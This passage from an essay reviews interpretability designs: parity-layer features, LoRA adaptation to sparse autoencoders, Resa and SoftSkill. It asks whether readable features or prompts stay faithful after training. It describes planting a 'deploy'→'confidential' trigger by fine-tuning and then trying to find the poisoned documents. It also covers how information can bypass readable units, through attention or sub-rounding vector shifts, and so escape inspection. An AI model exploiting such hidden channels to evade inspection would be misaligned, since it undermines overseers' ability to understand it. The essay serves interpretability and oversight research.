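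Mack and colleagues tested edits on three simple tasks, such as changing which pronoun the model predicts after an occupation. Changing the answer took fewer edits to the parity model's features than to SAE features in an ordinary transformer. The count somewhat favors the parity model, because swapping one active feature for another counts as one edit there but two in an SAE. A search chose the edits by how close they brought the activation to a target, so the result provides little evidence about whether a person could have chosen them from labels. Automatic descriptions fitted the parity features less well than SAE features, scoring 0.80 against 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of SAE, but the parity features showed almost no absorption.

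The paper says that no hidden channel can influence the MLPs. That is true of each MLP's direct input, but attention still reads the full activation, and the residual stream carries information around every MLP. Information that no feature represents could therefore travel through attention and affect the reply, or change which features a later MLP receives. Mack and colleagues also tried putting the bottleneck before attention. The loss was similar, but the features were harder to interpret.

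The researchers also fine-tuned the smaller model to produce a new behavior and tested whether its features could help find the altered training documents. They inserted "confidential" after "deploy" at 1,024 places in the training text, and the fine-tuned model learned the association perfectly on a test of 128 examples. They then hid 100 of the altered documents among 12,800 clean ones and searched for documents whose features resembled those on prompts containing "deploy". The search found altered documents more often than chance, but its precision was low and broadly similar to that of SAE features. It also required already knowing the trigger, and nobody had to infer the new behavior from labels.

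### Fitting a model to its dictionary

Building a new model is expensive, so other researchers train an existing model to work with its SAE's reconstructions. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) insert a frozen SAE, discard its reconstruction error, and train LoRA updates to the model's weights, aiming to match the original model's output probabilities.

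For Gemma 2 models, this removed 30% to 55% of the increase in loss the SAE caused, using only 15 million tokens. The benefit was larger with several SAEs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the loss fell from 7.83 to 2.78 with seven SAEs and from 11.00 to 5.78 with 15, though 5.78 is still very poor.

The adapted model can run with the error path closed at those layers, but the training objective rewards any way of getting the lost information through. Whether leakage is possible depends on which weights are trained. In the Gemma tests, Chen and colleagues trained only the layers after the SAE, so the feature values for a given text couldn't change, and the later layers could only learn to use them better. In the Llama tests they trained all the layers, so earlier ones could learn to encode the missing information in the feature values, much as the two-concept model did. In both cases the labels would need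 to be tested again, as after any fine-tuning.

In *Resa*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same procedure for a different purpose. They train an SAE on a reasoning model's activations, insert it after layer 12 of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, train LoRA updates throughout the model, and then remove the SAE. Some of the resulting models cost about a dollar to train and kept more than 97% of the reasoning performance of versions trained with reinforcement learning. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and answers, without the SAE, produced no meaningful reasoning.

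The paper calls these models transparent, but the finished model contains no dictionary, and its changes are ordinary weight updates. Some of those updates may even reflect the SAE's errors. If the SAE makes an activation 10% too short, the LoRA updates can compensate by making it 11% longer. That extra length stays when the researchers remove the SAE, and no feature would account for it. As with FSRL, a random dictionary would be a useful control, since the improvement may come from training the model to compensate for a disturbance.

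### A prompt that reads the same after training

*SoftSkill* (Tao, Teng and colleagues, 2026) confines training to a prompt that begins as readable words. The method replaces each token in a written set of instructions for an AI agent with its embedding, the vector that the model uses to represent the token. It then trains those vectors while the model stays frozen.

One test used ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, with instructions 2,806 tokens long. Training Qwen3.5-4B on 294 decisions from a stronger model's successful attempts raised the number of tasks it completed from 44 to 91 out of 134. It also got stuck in loops less often, and the median length of an attempt fell from 50 steps to eight.

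Every vector had moved slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.994 to its starting point. The nearest word in the vocabulary was still the original one at all 2,806 positions, so translating the trained prompt back into words would give exactly the original instructions, even though the agent now completed twice as many tasks.

Tao and colleagues confirmed that the change was in the part of each vector that its nearest word doesn't capture. When they moved each vector back to its nearest word, the agent succeeded and failed on exactly the same tasks as before training. A random displacement of the same total size raised successes only to 49, while half of the trained displacement raised them to 87. Training had therefore found a particular small change that the model was sensitive to. The detailed analysis covers one trained prompt, but the gain is too large to attribute to chance.

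This is the 0.71 and 0.72 problem with thousands of vectors instead of one score. Listing the nearest words gives the reader a rounded prompt, while the model receives the unrounded one. Engineers could avoid that mismatch in a feature record by rounding every edit to the precision printed in the record before applying it, both during and after training. Training could still exploit the choice of features, but not differences too small for the record to show.

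### How much training these designs have faced

| Design | What the readable units confine | What remains outside them | Training after which researchers examined the units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | All input to the answering network | Extra information in the scores | Small prediction tasks |
| Steerling-8B | Most of each word's score, partly through unlabelled concepts | The leftover part and all earlier layers | Pretraining on over a trillion tokens |
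| Parity layers | The direct input to each MLP | Attention and the residual stream | Pretraining, then fine-tuning on one planted association |
| Model adapted to an SAE | The activation wherever an SAE is in place | The weights | Matching the original model's outputs |
| *Resa* | One layer, during training only | The whole finished model | Matching outputs with the SAE in place |
| *SoftSkill* | Nothing beyond the starting point | The exact vectors | 294 decisions in a text game |

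Pretraining involves a lot of optimization, but it is a weak test of whether labels stay accurate under optimization pressure. The parity features were labeled only after pretraining, and Steerling-8B trained on its concept annotations throughout the main run, which helped keep its labels accurate. If a company later trained either model to be polite, it would put pressure on existing labels, possibly without anything to keep them accurate.

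None of these studies trained a finished system hard on a new reward and then asked people to predict its behavior from the readable units. *SoftSkill* comes closest to showing what such a test might find. In that study, a few hundred examples were enough to make the readable version useless as a guide to what had changed. Researchers could run a direct test by taking a model like Steerling-8B, removing the leftover part, rounding the concept scores, and training it on a politeness reward. Readers would then use the concept scores from before and after training to predict how the replies had changed, including the replies to professional reviewers.
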